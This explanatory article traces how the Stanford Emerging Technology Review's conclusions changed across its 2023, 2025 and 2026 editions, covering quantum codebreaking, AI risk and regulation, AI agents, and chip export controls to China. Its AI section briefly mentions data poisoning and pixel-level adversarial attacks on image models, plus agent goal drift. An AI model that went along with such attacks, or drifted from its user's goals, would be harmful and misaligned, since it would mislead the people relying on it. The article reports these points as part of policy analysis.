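# The Stanford Emerging Technology Review after 2023: the 2025 and 2026 editions and how their conclusions changed

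## The three editions and the fields each one covers

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (SETR) is a report for US policymakers on ten fields of science and technology. In it, Stanford University faculty explain to readers without technical training how each field works, what has happened in it lately and what it may mean for the economy, security and public policy. The university's School of Engineering produces the report with the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre on the same campus, and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Editions came out in November 2023, early 2025 and January 2026.

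The project grew out of a 2022 visit to Stanford University by senior US officials, who asked what they needed to know about emerging technologies there. The co-chairs recall in the foreword to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2023* (2023) that no one person had a good answer, and that they discovered many of the university's leading scientists and engineers did not know one another. They use "policymakers" to mean legislators, federal officials, state and local governments, investors and company heads.

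Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state who directs the Hoover Institution, chairs the 2026 edition with Jennifer Widom, the dean of engineering, and Amy Zegart, a senior fellow at Hoover. The economist John B. Taylor was a fourth co-chair in 2023 and 2025. Herbert Lin, a Hoover research fellow, has directed the project from the start and is its editor in chief.

A tenured professor leads each chapter and presents it at a seminar, where colleagues from inside and outside the field discuss it. Postdoctoral scholars and undergraduates interview other faculty and draft background material. For the first edition, they held seventy-five interviews across thirty departments.

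Each field's chapter opens with three key takeaways, followed by an overview of basic concepts, key developments, and an outlook titled "Over the Horizon". Policy questions came at the end of the outlook in 2023 and 2025 but have their own section in 2026. Two further chapters cover all ten fields. One discusses common themes such as research funding, talent and hype, and grew from twelve themes in 2023 to fourteen in 2025 and fifteen in 2026. The other groups applications of the technologies by policy area.

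In all three forewords, the co-chairs caution that SETR offers "a view from Stanford, not the view from Stanford". Professors who took part may disagree with parts of it, and their colleagues would probably weigh the same developments differently.

Stanford launched the first edition on 14 November 2023, according to The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution and School of Engineering launch emerging technology review* (2023). The co-chairs promised a new one every year, but none appeared in 2024. The team says on the review's website that it postponed production until a new administration was in office at the start of 2025. That timing suits a project whose faculty brief Congress, the White House and federal departments, since many officials were about to leave in late 2024. The Hoover Institution scheduled the debut of the third edition in Washington for 28 January 2026, with Senators Dave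 McCormick and Chris Coons among the speakers.

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (Stanford University, 2026) includes updates only through December 2025, according to its copyright page, and some passages are older. Its comparison of Chinese and American quantum hardware, for instance, describes the position in August 2025. In mid-November 2026, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (SETR) website had no announcement of a 2027 edition. Its newest items were short pieces by SETR faculty on fields from the 2026 list, the latest from September.

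### How the list of ten has changed

| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | Artificial Intelligence | Artificial Intelligence |
| Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology | Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology | Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology |
| Cryptography | Cryptography | Cryptography and Computer Security |
| Materials Science | Materials Science | Materials Science |
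| Neuroscience | Neuroscience | Neuroscience |
| Robotics | Robotics | Robotics |
| Semiconductors | Semiconductors | Semiconductors |
| Space | Space | Space |
| Sustainable Energy Technologies | Sustainable Energy Technologies | Energy Technologies |
| Nuclear Technologies | Lasers | Quantum Technologies |

Nine fields appear in all three editions, though two of them were renamed in 2026. The tenth field changed in both 2025 and 2026. In the 2026 foreword, the co-chairs count eight constant fields but don't list them. They may have subtracted one field for each new edition, overlooking that the second change replaced the field added in the first.

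Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Nuclear Technologies* (2023) covered only energy, not nuclear medicine or weapons. It dealt with fission reactors, their fuel and waste, and fusion. In December 2022, a fusion experiment at the National Ignition Facility in California had released 1.53 times as much energy from a fuel pellet as the lasers put in. For Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2025* (2025), the co-chairs combined the nuclear chapter with the one on sustainable energy. Fission and fusion still appear in the 2026 edition's energy takeaways.

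The merger made room for lasers as a separate field, but only in the 2025 edition. In 2026 the co-chairs moved lasers into the crosscutting themes because they considered the field more of an enabling technology. None of the fifteen themes in Stanford University's executive summary for that year mentions lasers in its title, so a reader following the field from 2025 to 2026 has no heading to look under.

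The foreword gives no reason for the two new chapter names. The executive summary hints at one for cryptography, since the first takeaway is that cryptography alone cannot secure cyberspace and has to work together with the broader field of computer security. The energy chapter dropped "sustainable" from its name in an edition whose takeaways describe a US turn from climate urgency to energy dominance. The editors do not connect the two changes, and their website still introduces the renamed field with a sentence about the transition to sustainable energy.

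The co-chairs chose the 2023 fields because Stanford had deep expertise in them and because many appeared on lists of critical technologies from the White House and other government departments. For 2026, the editors cite lists from government, industry, universities and think tanks, along with conversations with colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere. They do not rank the ten fields. They have warned from the beginning that a field may leave the list without having failed, because fields overlap and people draw the boundaries between them differently.

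### Quantum computing, 2025 and 2026

The 2025 edition had no chapter on quantum computing because the co-chairs judged that, even with breakthroughs, quantum machines would not meet many important computing needs. They covered the subject in the chip chapter to emphasise this. They added a quantum chapter in 2026 because of the attention the field was attracting, citing "so much current interest in and concern about" quantum computing, sensing and communications.

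An ordinary computer stores information in bits, which are either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses quantum bits, or qubits, which can be in several states at once, and for a few kinds of problem an algorithm can use this to run far faster. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found such an algorithm for factoring large numbers. The difficulty of factoring protects much of today's public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a private key can read it.

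No machine can yet run Shor's algorithm on numbers of practical size, because slight vibrations or temperature changes cause errors in qubits. Engineers try to raise the fidelity, or accuracy, of each operation, and they correct the remaining errors by combining hundreds or thousands of physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit.

The chip chapter covered quantum computing from the start. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2023) included a takeaway that it might solve certain specialised problems, while experts debated its wider prospects. In Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2025), Mark Horowitz and colleagues gave the subject a page or two. They wrote that commercial viability remained years away and the timeline was uncertain. Recent work had improved the fidelity of around thirty qubits, but broadly useful machines would need a hundred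 to a thousand times as many high-quality qubits. Many groups were looking for practical applications, but none had publicised one.

*Quantum Technologies* (2026), by Jon Simon and colleagues for the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, covers quantum computing, communication and sensing in twenty-five pages. Its first takeaway is that quantum computing is making "clear progress toward solving practical problems", and the first such problem it lists is breaking existing public-key encryption.

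In the chapter's main technical news, Simon and colleagues report that three kinds of quantum hardware (trapped ions, neutral atoms and superconducting circuits) have now passed the break-even point for error correction. The operations used to correct errors can themselves go wrong, so correction helps only when they are accurate enough. At a fidelity of around 99 percent, correction removes about as many errors as it adds. Researchers broadly agree that practical machines become possible above 99.9 percent. Simon and colleagues also forecast that a quantum computer that comes online in five to fifteen years could break RSA-2048, the most common public-key algorithm, in days to weeks.

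The estimate for RSA-2048 draws on a paper that Craig Gidney posted in May 2025, and the window of five to fifteen years comes from an April 2025 announcement by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Both sources appeared after the 2025 edition.

Simon and colleagues also put the current record at forty-eight logical qubits, citing a 2024 paper that was available for the 2025 edition but not used in it. They give no date or reference for when the break-even point was crossed, so readers cannot tell from the chapter whether it happened between the two editions. They say neutral atoms have become a true competitor over the past decade, whereas Horowitz and colleagues named only trapped-ion and superconducting machines as the most advanced.

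The rise from thirty qubits in 2025 to "thousands of atomic qubits" in 2026 does not show a hundredfold improvement, because the thirty were qubits of improved fidelity and the thousands are the physical qubits in the largest machines. The 2025 figures imply that 3,000 to 30,000 high-quality qubits are still needed, while the 2026 chapter says useful work needs about a million physical ones. If "high-quality" meant something close to "logical", the two estimates may be consistent, since Simon and colleagues expect codebreaking to take thousands of logical qubits. They convert this to "millions" of physical qubits and cite Gidney's paper, although its title gives a figure below one million.

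The authorship also changed. Horowitz is an electrical engineer and computer scientist, while Simon is a physicist who develops hardware to control and read out quantum computers. A specialist would probably see more movement in his own field and give it more weight. The change was only partial, since David Schuster, an applied physicist, contributed to both chapters.

The change of format probably affected the takeaways on quantum computing more than the change of authors did. The 2025 chip chapter had three takeaways for all of computing hardware, and the one on quantum computing was a warning that the United States would need innovation in the rest of information technology even if quantum machines succeeded. A quantum chapter has to open with quantum technology itself. The body text of the two chapters is similar, and both groups expect quantum computers to complement ordinary ones and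 to serve a limited class of problems. Simon and colleagues add that nobody has yet achieved a quantum advantage on any useful real-world problem, that the error rates of present logical qubits are orders of magnitude too high, and that the field will remain a niche unless practical algorithms for other uses appear. According to an August 2026 Stanford Emerging Technology Review summary of Simon's account, practical applications still require major advances in hardware, error correction and algorithms.

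The editions therefore differ mostly in emphasis. The substantive addition is the estimate for RSA-2048, which includes a time frame that later events can confirm or refute.

### Comparing the wording

A statement may be repeated, reworded, dropped or added from one edition to the next, but none of these is enough to establish what the authors think.

Wording that is unchanged between editions may express a settled view, or it may not have been reviewed. The co-chairs wrote in 2025 that Chinese contributions to the Nature Index, which tracks papers in eighty-two leading science journals, overtook American ones for the first time in 2024. Their footnote cites an article from May 2023, so the 2024 date cannot be right. The Stanford University foreword of 2026 repeats the sentence with the same date.

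In 2023 and 2025, the co-chairs presented SETR as the "best collective judgment" about its ten fields, with leading experts as guides. In 2026, they call it "an informed judgment", with SETR's faculty as guides. The foreword gives no explanation for the change. The co-chairs may have retreated from claiming consensus, or an editor may have wanted a more modest phrase.

Omissions are even weaker evidence of a change in view. The first of four guiding observations in the 2023 foreword was that policymakers need better resources for understanding technology. The 2025 and 2026 forewords omit it, but the co-chairs almost certainly still believe it, since the whole project depends on it. Additions can also mislead, because every chapter gained a separate policy section in 2026. A policy judgment that first appears there may be an old opinion that previously had no room.

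A revised conclusion is more likely to reflect a change of view when the notes cite evidence newer than the previous edition, when the body of the chapter changes along with its takeaways, and when the same people wrote both versions. The RSA-2048 forecast is supported by newer evidence. The phrase "clear progress" is a much weaker sign of a change of view, because the body of the chapter keeps most of the caution from 2025.

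## How the judgments on AI progress and risk changed

The AI chapter has three takeaways. The one on AI's importance has hardly changed since 2023, and the one on AI's failures has changed by a few words. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review has replaced the last takeaway in every edition.

| Subject | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | AI is advancing other sciences and, like electricity and the internet, could transform how society operates | AI is "supercharging" other sciences and could transform societies, economies and politics worldwide | Same as 2025 |
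| Failures | Even the most advanced AI fails in ways that are unpredictable, little appreciated, hard to fix and not explainable | Same, with an added clause on rapid progress | Omits "not explainable" and adds vulnerability to cyberattacks |
| Risk and governance | Experts disagree on whether AI poses a long-term existential risk and whether its present weaknesses matter more | Mandatory rules will face stiff opposition, and voluntary ones are likelier to gain support | Nations are competing to shape the global rules and standards for AI |

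The information in the chapters is older than their edition years suggest. The notes to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's 2023 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence*, run to September of that year. The 2025 chapter of the same name covers the Nobel Prizes of October 2024 but treats President Biden's executive order on AI as still in force. A passage on copyright in the 2026 chapter gives the time of writing as September 2025.

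Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, appears as faculty adviser in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review web summaries for both 2025 and 2026. The differences between the two chapters are therefore probably not due to a change of lead scientist.

### Economic importance and cost

The comparison of AI with electricity and the internet remained in the review despite large swings in investment. The 2025 edition reported that private investment in AI start-ups had fallen for a second year, to $95.99 billion in 2023. The 2026 edition reported a record $150.79 billion for 2024. The takeaway concerns AI's potential and gives no date, so neither figure affects it.

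The investment figures are also hard to compare across editions. The 2023 edition gives private investment in 2021 as more than $93 billion, while the later editions give over $120 billion for the same year. For the size of the whole AI market, the 2023 and 2025 editions use figures from Grand View Research, and the 2026 edition uses Statista.

All three chapters use GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to show what training a large model costs. Training it reportedly took about 100 days on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, at $10,000 each. The chips alone come to $250 million, and the chapters put the total hardware cost at "at least a few hundred million dollars". This is the price of the equipment, which its owner can reuse for other models.

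The example was two and a half years old by the time of the 2026 chapter, although the chapter's list of leading models was updated to include Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chapter also kept a 2023 estimate that one ChatGPT query uses about 2 watt-hours. It added that the cost of answering queries had risen substantially with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they respond.

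The 2023 edition estimated GPT-4's training text at around a million books, or hundreds of gigabytes. The 2025 and 2026 editions put it at about 100 million books, or 10 trillion words. Both figures describe the same model, so the hundredfold increase is a revision of the estimate and does not show that newer models use more data. None of the editions explains the revision or attaches a note to either figure.

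The 2026 edition also keeps a Goldman Sachs forecast from April 2023 that generative AI, which produces new text, images and other material, could add $7 trillion to global GDP over ten years if people adopt it widely. The AI chapter says the technology "could" produce this gain. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Technology Applications by Policy Area* (2026), a later chapter, says it "is expected to", which is more confident wording for the same forecast.

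The prediction about jobs also became firmer. The 2025 edition said that "some researchers expect" more workers to use AI, or lose their jobs to it, within five to ten years. The 2026 edition made the same prediction without attributing it to researchers. The rest of the passage is almost the same, including the statement that "uncertainty abounds." All three chapters note that new technologies have not historically caused a long-term net loss of jobs.

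The 2026 edition adds the judgment that progress is shifting from ever more resource-intensive models to more efficient ones. For example, engineers can save computing power by storing numbers with fewer bits, because small errors tend to average out over a very large number of calculations. Scale is still necessary, however, and the 2026 edition still calls large national computing resources a source of geopolitical influence.

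### Failure modes

The 2026 takeaway omits "not explainable", but the review's view on this did not change. An explainable system can give the reasoning and data behind its conclusions. The 2023 edition described AI as mostly incapable of this, and the 2026 edition states that AI systems "generally cannot explain their reasoning or data sources". The review's web summary of the 2026 chapter still lists explainability first among the risks.

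The addition of cyberattacks has somewhat more support. The Review changed the name of one entry from "spoofing" to "vulnerability to attacks" and warned that newer systems, specifically AI agents and multimodal models (which combine text, images and sound), give attackers more ways in.

In other respects the 2026 treatment is thinner. It drops the entry on data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, and a study in which attacks built on a substitute model worked on the real target up to 80 percent of the time. It keeps the example of a stop sign that a model mistakes for a yield sign after someone changes a few pixels, and refers readers to the chapter on cryptography and computer security for more detail.

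New evidence changed the judgment on deepfakes, which are realistic but fake audio and video. The 2025 edition described several cases from elections. In Slovakia, a fake recording appeared to capture a candidate discussing how to rig the vote, and in New Hampshire, automated calls imitating President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the primary. After the 2024 US elections, the Review concluded that deepfakes had been less disruptive than many people feared and that cruder manipulations, or "cheap fakes", had been more common. It still expressed concern about future elections as the technology improves.

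### AI agents

Neither earlier chapter had a section on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* describes companies starting to use agents for customer service and invoice processing, but concludes that agents "face major limitations" in memory, reliability and interoperability.

The memory problem arises because language models can handle only a limited number of tokens, which are words or parts of words, at a time. This limit, the context length, covers both what the model reads and what it writes. An agent may therefore lose track of a meeting time that its user mentioned in an earlier session. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reported that context lengths had grown dramatically but were still too short for many multistep tasks, and that work on long-term storage was at an early stage.

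Agents with enough memory can still be unreliable, and the authors describe three ways in which they fail:

- **Goal drift:** the agent stops pursuing its original objective consistently and turns to less relevant ones.
- **Infinite loops:** it repeats the same actions or reasoning steps without making progress.
- **Resource exhaustion:** complex processing, repeated retries or inefficient algorithms use so much computing power or memory that the system slows down or fails.

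Most agents also could not communicate smoothly with each other or with outside systems. In November 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had introduced a partial remedy called the Model Context Protocol. This open standard lets an agent read files, run functions and connect to outside tools and data. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since adopted it.

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review gives no failure rates for agents and cites no tests of these limitations, so its verdict is hard to check precisely. Software development in 2026 offers a partial test, though. Anthropic stated in a securities filing, which Infobae reported in October 2026, that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing each line.

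In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company based these estimates on ratings by its own models.

This work is far more demanding than setting a daily agenda, one of the uses that the 2026 edition mentions. But reliability is still a problem. FrontierCode 2.0, a test that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, measures whether a project's maintainer would accept AI-written changes. In a comparison that Anthropic published in November, its Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, at 49.1 percent.

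The judgment on agents may have been fair in September 2025, but it now understates what they can do in software. The 2026 figures come from supervised work and don't measure goal drift or memory across sessions, so they don't show how well agents perform on long tasks without supervision.

### Existential risk

The 2023 edition devoted a takeaway and a section to the debate over existential risk. The discussion began with the suggestion that large language models showed the first "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Such a system would run on a computer, so it would probably learn much faster than people and soon surpass them.

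The editions then describe two positions on AI risk. In May 2023, a group of senior AI researchers stated that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They worried that, without good governance, future systems could threaten humanity's survival. Others replied that talk of unlikely doomsday scenarios distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

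The 2025 chapter of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review kept the section but dropped the May 2023 statement and the worry behind it. It kept the reply, which still began "Others suggest" even though the position it answered was gone. The chapter also changed "the prospect" that AGI would soon arrive to "the belief in some quarters", and added that nobody had presented substantial evidence that current models had such abilities. This version explained why some people reject the concern but not why prominent researchers hold it.

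The 2026 AI chapter has no section on existential risk, and the subject is also missing from the fifteen crosscutting themes in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) summary. Related concerns do appear in the foreword, where the Stanford University co-chairs call for scientific cooperation with China to reduce shared dangers, including disasters involving AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

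The chapter on crosscutting themes also includes a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI and winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, that AI will surpass human intelligence. The chapter uses it to illustrate how progress can surprise even experts, then gives a history of "AI winters", periods when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. It does not discuss what an AI more intelligent than humans might do to people.

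The Stanford Emerging Technology Review gives no reason for removing the section. A shift in political interest may have played a part, since the Review notes that the 2025 AI summit in France emphasized innovation and adoption more than earlier summits, which had focused on safety. The debate may also have seemed too speculative for a short introduction.

Public interest in the question returned after publication. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew wide attention to the odds that AI researchers give for a catastrophe, often 10 or 20 percent and sometimes far higher. Lawmakers and investors began asking why companies were racing to build something that their own researchers feared. Their questions show that SETR's intended readers wanted to understand the debate, though not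 that the risk is real, and the 2023 chapter explains that debate better than either of its successors.

### Regulation

The 2023 Stanford Emerging Technology Review described research on basic AI technologies as "difficult if not impossible to regulate". It argued that other countries had strong incentives to continue this research whatever the United States did, and that competition would also undermine voluntary limits by companies. Regulating particular uses of AI would be easier, because fields such as healthcare, finance and law already had regulators.

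The 2025 edition narrowed the claim. It described regulating basic research across borders as difficult even among like-minded countries, but applied the phrase "may well be impossible" only to agreement between strategic rivals. The 2026 chapter omitted the argument.

The 2025 takeaway on mandatory and voluntary rules seems to conflict with this argument, since the 2025 edition still expressed doubt that companies would restrain their research while foreign rivals did not. The two judgments are compatible if companies support voluntary rules that require little of them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI organisations agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risks, but they did not have to stop any particular research.

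The Stanford Emerging Technology Review had a recent example of opposition to mandatory rules in California. In September 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of advanced models liable for catastrophic harms unless they had taken certain precautions. Critics objected to its definition of an advanced model and to the burden on start-ups and universities. They also thought it unfair to hold developers responsible for harmful applications that others built.

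The European Union had already taken a different course. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, with mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and foundation models. Thirteen independent experts also wrote a voluntary code of practice for the Act, with input from nearly a thousand participants. Model developers can follow it to show that they meet some of the law's requirements, so the choice between mandatory and voluntary rules is less clear-cut than the 2025 takeaway implies.

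In the United States, the Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order, which had required developers of certain powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Several states moved in the opposite direction. The 2026 chapter of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review lists these examples:

| State | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Colorado | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems have duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination |
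| Texas | The law prohibits AI systems for behavioural manipulation, discrimination or deepfakes |
| California | Developers of generative AI must disclose information about their training data |

Colorado's bill dates from 2024, so the 2025 edition could have included it alongside the California veto. These laws show that mandatory rules can pass despite opposition. But they mostly address specific uses and present harms, which the Review had predicted would be easier to regulate, so they are weaker evidence that rules against catastrophic risks can pass.

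The 2026 takeaway treats regulation mainly as a contest between nations, in which a country gains influence if others adopt its standards or make their rules compatible with them. The 2026 edition does not revisit the 2025 edition's prediction about opposition from companies and researchers.

By late 2026, some company leaders were asking for binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing of advanced models. The legislation would also let the government block risky training, and would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

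The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed an earlier call by Amodei for a slowdown, but that does not mean they endorsed the bill's details. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies would shape the rules to their own advantage, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The 2025 edition correctly predicted opposition to mandatory rules, but in this dispute the opposition came from the president's circle, while the head of a leading AI company argued for the rules.

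## How the judgments on chips and competition with China changed

The chip takeaways of 2023 and 2025 were about engineering. In 2026, one of the three is about China.

| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law is ending, with profound implications for hardware and software | Demand from AI is driving innovation in chip fabrication | Demand from AI is driving innovation in fabrication, memory and the links between chips |
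| New methods let engineers add innovations to existing systems at low cost | Advances in memory and in the links between chips are critical for modern applications | Chipmaking is the most precise manufacturing process that exists, and other fields use it too |
| Quantum computing may solve some specialised problems | Even if quantum computing succeeds, the United States will need innovation in the rest of computing | Containment constrains China in the short term but is likely to make it less vulnerable to Western pressure |

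The 2026 edition combines two takeaways from 2025 into its first one and moves quantum computing to its own chapter. These changes made room for two new takeaways, so the one on China did not replace an abandoned judgment.

### Moore's law and the demand from AI

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, observed that the cost of making a transistor, the basic switch in a chip, was falling exponentially. People usually state Moore's law as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every few years. A chip cost about the same to make however many transistors it held, so if the number doubled every two years, the cost per transistor would halve every two years and fall to one thirty-second in ten years.

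All three editions chart this cost with data from a July 2019 presentation by Steve Mollenkopf of Qualcomm, a chip designer. The actual cost follows the predicted curve from 2004 to about 2012, then levels off while the prediction keeps falling. In a note, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review calls the chart's linear scale "a clear indication that Moore's law is over", because engineers normally plot these costs on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence because any exponential decline looks almost flat in its later years on a linear scale. The gap between the two curves is better evidence, though the chart doesn't cover costs after 2019.

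The 2025 takeaways don't mention the end of Moore's law, but the chapter still charts and explains it, so the omission does not indicate a change of view. The 2025 edition had turned to what engineers could do instead.

AI made that work urgent. AI processors need a constant supply of data, and representing information in the wires between chips takes several orders of magnitude more energy than representing it inside a chip. One remedy, called 2.5-D integration, mounts processors and memory side by side on a shared base that connects them. Another uses photonic links, which carry data as light. The resulting machines are powerful but produce a lot of heat. In the 2026 chip chapter of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, Horowitz and colleagues describe an Nvidia rack of seventy-two processors that gives off 120 kilowatts of heat, compared with the roughly 1 kilowatt of power an average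 US household uses.

### Manufacturing in Taiwan and the United States

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design. According to the 2025 and 2026 editions, it controlled over 60 percent of the world's contract chip manufacturing and 90 percent of advanced chip manufacturing in 2024. Plants in the United States accounted for 37 percent of global chip production in 1990 and 12 percent in 2021.

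These shares are measured against different totals, because contract manufacturing excludes chips that companies such as Intel make to their own designs. The 2023 edition gave almost the same percentages for Taiwan, but as its share of all chips and of the most advanced ones.

The US figure dates from the year before the CHIPS Act, so it cannot show whether the act has worked. The act set aside $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing, research and training. The 2023 edition reported that companies had announced $166 billion of investments within a year, many of which depended on federal aid. The later editions give no new total. Both say, in identical words, that the act has not yet been fully implemented, partly because "not enough time has elapsed". That reason was easier to defend in early 2025 than in January 2026, almost three and a half years after the act became law.

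The language on Taiwan became milder, although TSMC's dominance had not lessened. The 2023 edition noted China's refusal to rule out force and said that "few scenarios are more dire" than Chinese control of Taiwan and dominance in chip manufacturing. The later chapters refer to political tensions, trade disputes and potential conflict.

The 2026 chapter adds that the US government acquired 10 percent of Intel in August 2025 by converting awarded but unused CHIPS Act grants into shares. The government has no board seat or governance rights. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 percent if Intel loses majority control of its business making chips for other companies.

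Horowitz and colleagues consider the deal unusual and a possible sign of more active government involvement in strategic industries. They report analysts' fears that Intel will align its decisions with political preferences, that the stake will distort competition, and that national security goals will take priority over a competitive product line. The only point they mention in the deal's favor is its aim of expanding domestic chipmaking.

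Horowitz and colleagues note earlier in the chapter that some analysts and former directors want Intel to separate chip design from manufacturing. The warrant makes that harder, because selling the manufacturing business could trigger it and dilute other shareholders' holdings. They do not connect the warrant to the proposed separation.

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2025) treated industrial policy more even-handedly. The editors described the CHIPS Act as an attempt to gain some benefits of authoritarian direction while preserving democratic values. They presented both the objection that the government would be choosing winners and losers and the reply that the United States needed such policies to offset its rivals' advantages. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2026) omits this passage,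 although the Intel deal had made the question more pressing.

### Export controls in the earlier editions

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had explained the aim in a speech three weeks earlier. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead but now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible". Japan and the Netherlands later agreed to similar restrictions.

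The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2023 already expressed doubt in its chip chapter that the West's lead would last, partly because of Moore's law. Physical limits apply to every country, and the West will reach them first because it is ahead. Once new technology brings only small improvements, older technology is not far behind. The chapter also said that export controls give China a reason to develop its own expertise and give Chinese firms a larger home market.

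This last point is essentially the 2026 takeaway. The judgment has been in the review since its first edition, but it moved from the closing pages of the 2023 chapter to the opening list of the 2026 chapter.

The 2025 chip chapter does not discuss export controls. The crosscutting themes still covered them, and there the Stanford Emerging Technology Review observed that falling costs spread technology "despite efforts, such as export controls, to delay this spread". It also warned that the United States could extend a monopoly for a while but not indefinitely. The 2026 edition named export controls as a way to extend one.

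The section on containment in the 2026 chip chapter does not use the argument that a lead in chips is worth less as Moore's law slows. That argument would apply even if Chinese industrial policy failed. But the same chapter contains evidence against it. Nvidia reports that its optimisations have cut the energy needed for computations by a factor of a thousand, even though transistor costs are falling more slowly. If specialised design continues to bring gains of this kind, a lead in chips will remain valuable.

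### The containment argument step by step

Horowitz and colleagues use "strategic technology containment" for measures intended to preserve Western advantages in innovation, industry and defence by restricting China's access to high technology. Export controls on chips are the main example. The term also covers limits on Chinese telecommunications suppliers, such as the US ban on sales of certain equipment from Huawei and ZTE.

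Horowitz and colleagues first argue that the controls slow China down. They describe supply delays, steep price increases, job cuts and postponed factory expansions. They write that China has had to fall back on older chip technology and that its ambitions in AI and advanced computing have suffered. They cite a February 2024 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as evidence of this disruption. That report came out ten months before the US rules of December 2024, which the chapter describes in most detail, so it is evidence only about the earlier controls.

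The Stanford Emerging Technology Review also says the December 2024 rules blocked China's access to the most advanced machines from ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker. But according to the 2023 edition, the earlier US, Japanese and Dutch limits had already created a "near-total blockage" of equipment for leading-edge chips.

China has responded with subsidies, faster investment and support for domestic chip design. It produces twice as many chip-design papers as the United States and has advanced new chip materials such as carbon nanotubes. It has also used smuggling and shell companies to obtain chips and equipment. Horowitz and colleagues give no amounts for the subsidies and cite no references for this list. Paper counts measure research activity, not the ability to manufacture.

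The section on memory chips has better evidence of industrial progress. Chinese companies have sold less advanced memory so cheaply, possibly below cost, that South Korea's Samsung and Hynix left that business. The Chinese companies have since been told to move to more advanced types. This shows that China can take over part of a market, but it does not show that export controls caused China to try.

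China also retaliated directly against new US chip restrictions. In December 2024 it announced a total ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and some other materials. The ban made containment more harmful to the United States, but it did not by itself reduce China's need for Western technology.

The final step, in which China becomes less dependent on the West, is a prediction. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review says in the takeaway that containment efforts are "likely" to have this result, but in the body of the chapter it says only that they "may". It gives no date for the change and no measure of dependence, so the forecast is harder to check than the one about quantum codebreaking.

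The takeaway is a prediction that China will become harder to pressure, not that it will catch up. China could become less dependent on Western chips and still have less computing power than the United States.

### The case for controls

The 2026 edition gives more space to the drawbacks of controls than to their defence, but some of its material supports them, most strongly its account of how advanced chips are made. ASML is the only company that can build and service machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography. In these machines, laser pulses vaporise tin droplets to produce light of a very short wavelength, and extremely flat mirrors focus it to form the circuit patterns. A regular machine costs about $200 million and the newest kind about $370 million, and ASML can make only a handful a year.

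US national laboratories developed much of the underlying technology in the 1990s, and nobody objected when ASML applied for a licence. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review uses this history to show that policies from thirty years ago may need to be reassessed. The history also shows that a government can restrict physical equipment from a single supplier much more easily than it can restrict knowledge.

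The Stanford Emerging Technology Review moved closer to this position on AI between 2025 and 2026. Both editions argue that technology generally spreads quickly, with some exceptions. The 2025 edition attributes the dominance of a few AI companies to the newness of large language models, which had not yet had time to spread. The 2026 edition attributes it to the need for scale and scarce resources, and compares AI with nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is access to fissile material rather than knowledge. If that comparison is right, controls on chips could work for longer than controls on most other technologies.

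Defenders of the controls can also argue that China would have sought independence in any case. The 2026 edition describes China's two decades of strategic investment in biotechnology and does not present this as a reaction to export controls. If China would have built its own chip industry anyway, the controls delayed it and did less harm than the takeaway implies.

The editors accept that a delay has value because it lets policymakers prepare for a technology's spread. They object that buying time "becomes an end unto itself" while the government neglects measures such as immigration reform to attract foreign talent. A supporter of controls could agree with this criticism of how the United States uses the delay.

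Export controls also hinder some research in the United States. The 2025 and 2026 editions both report that some researchers avoid foreign collaboration because they fear that the government may now treat their fundamental research as export-controlled. They compare broad restrictions to a meat axe and call for more precise ones.

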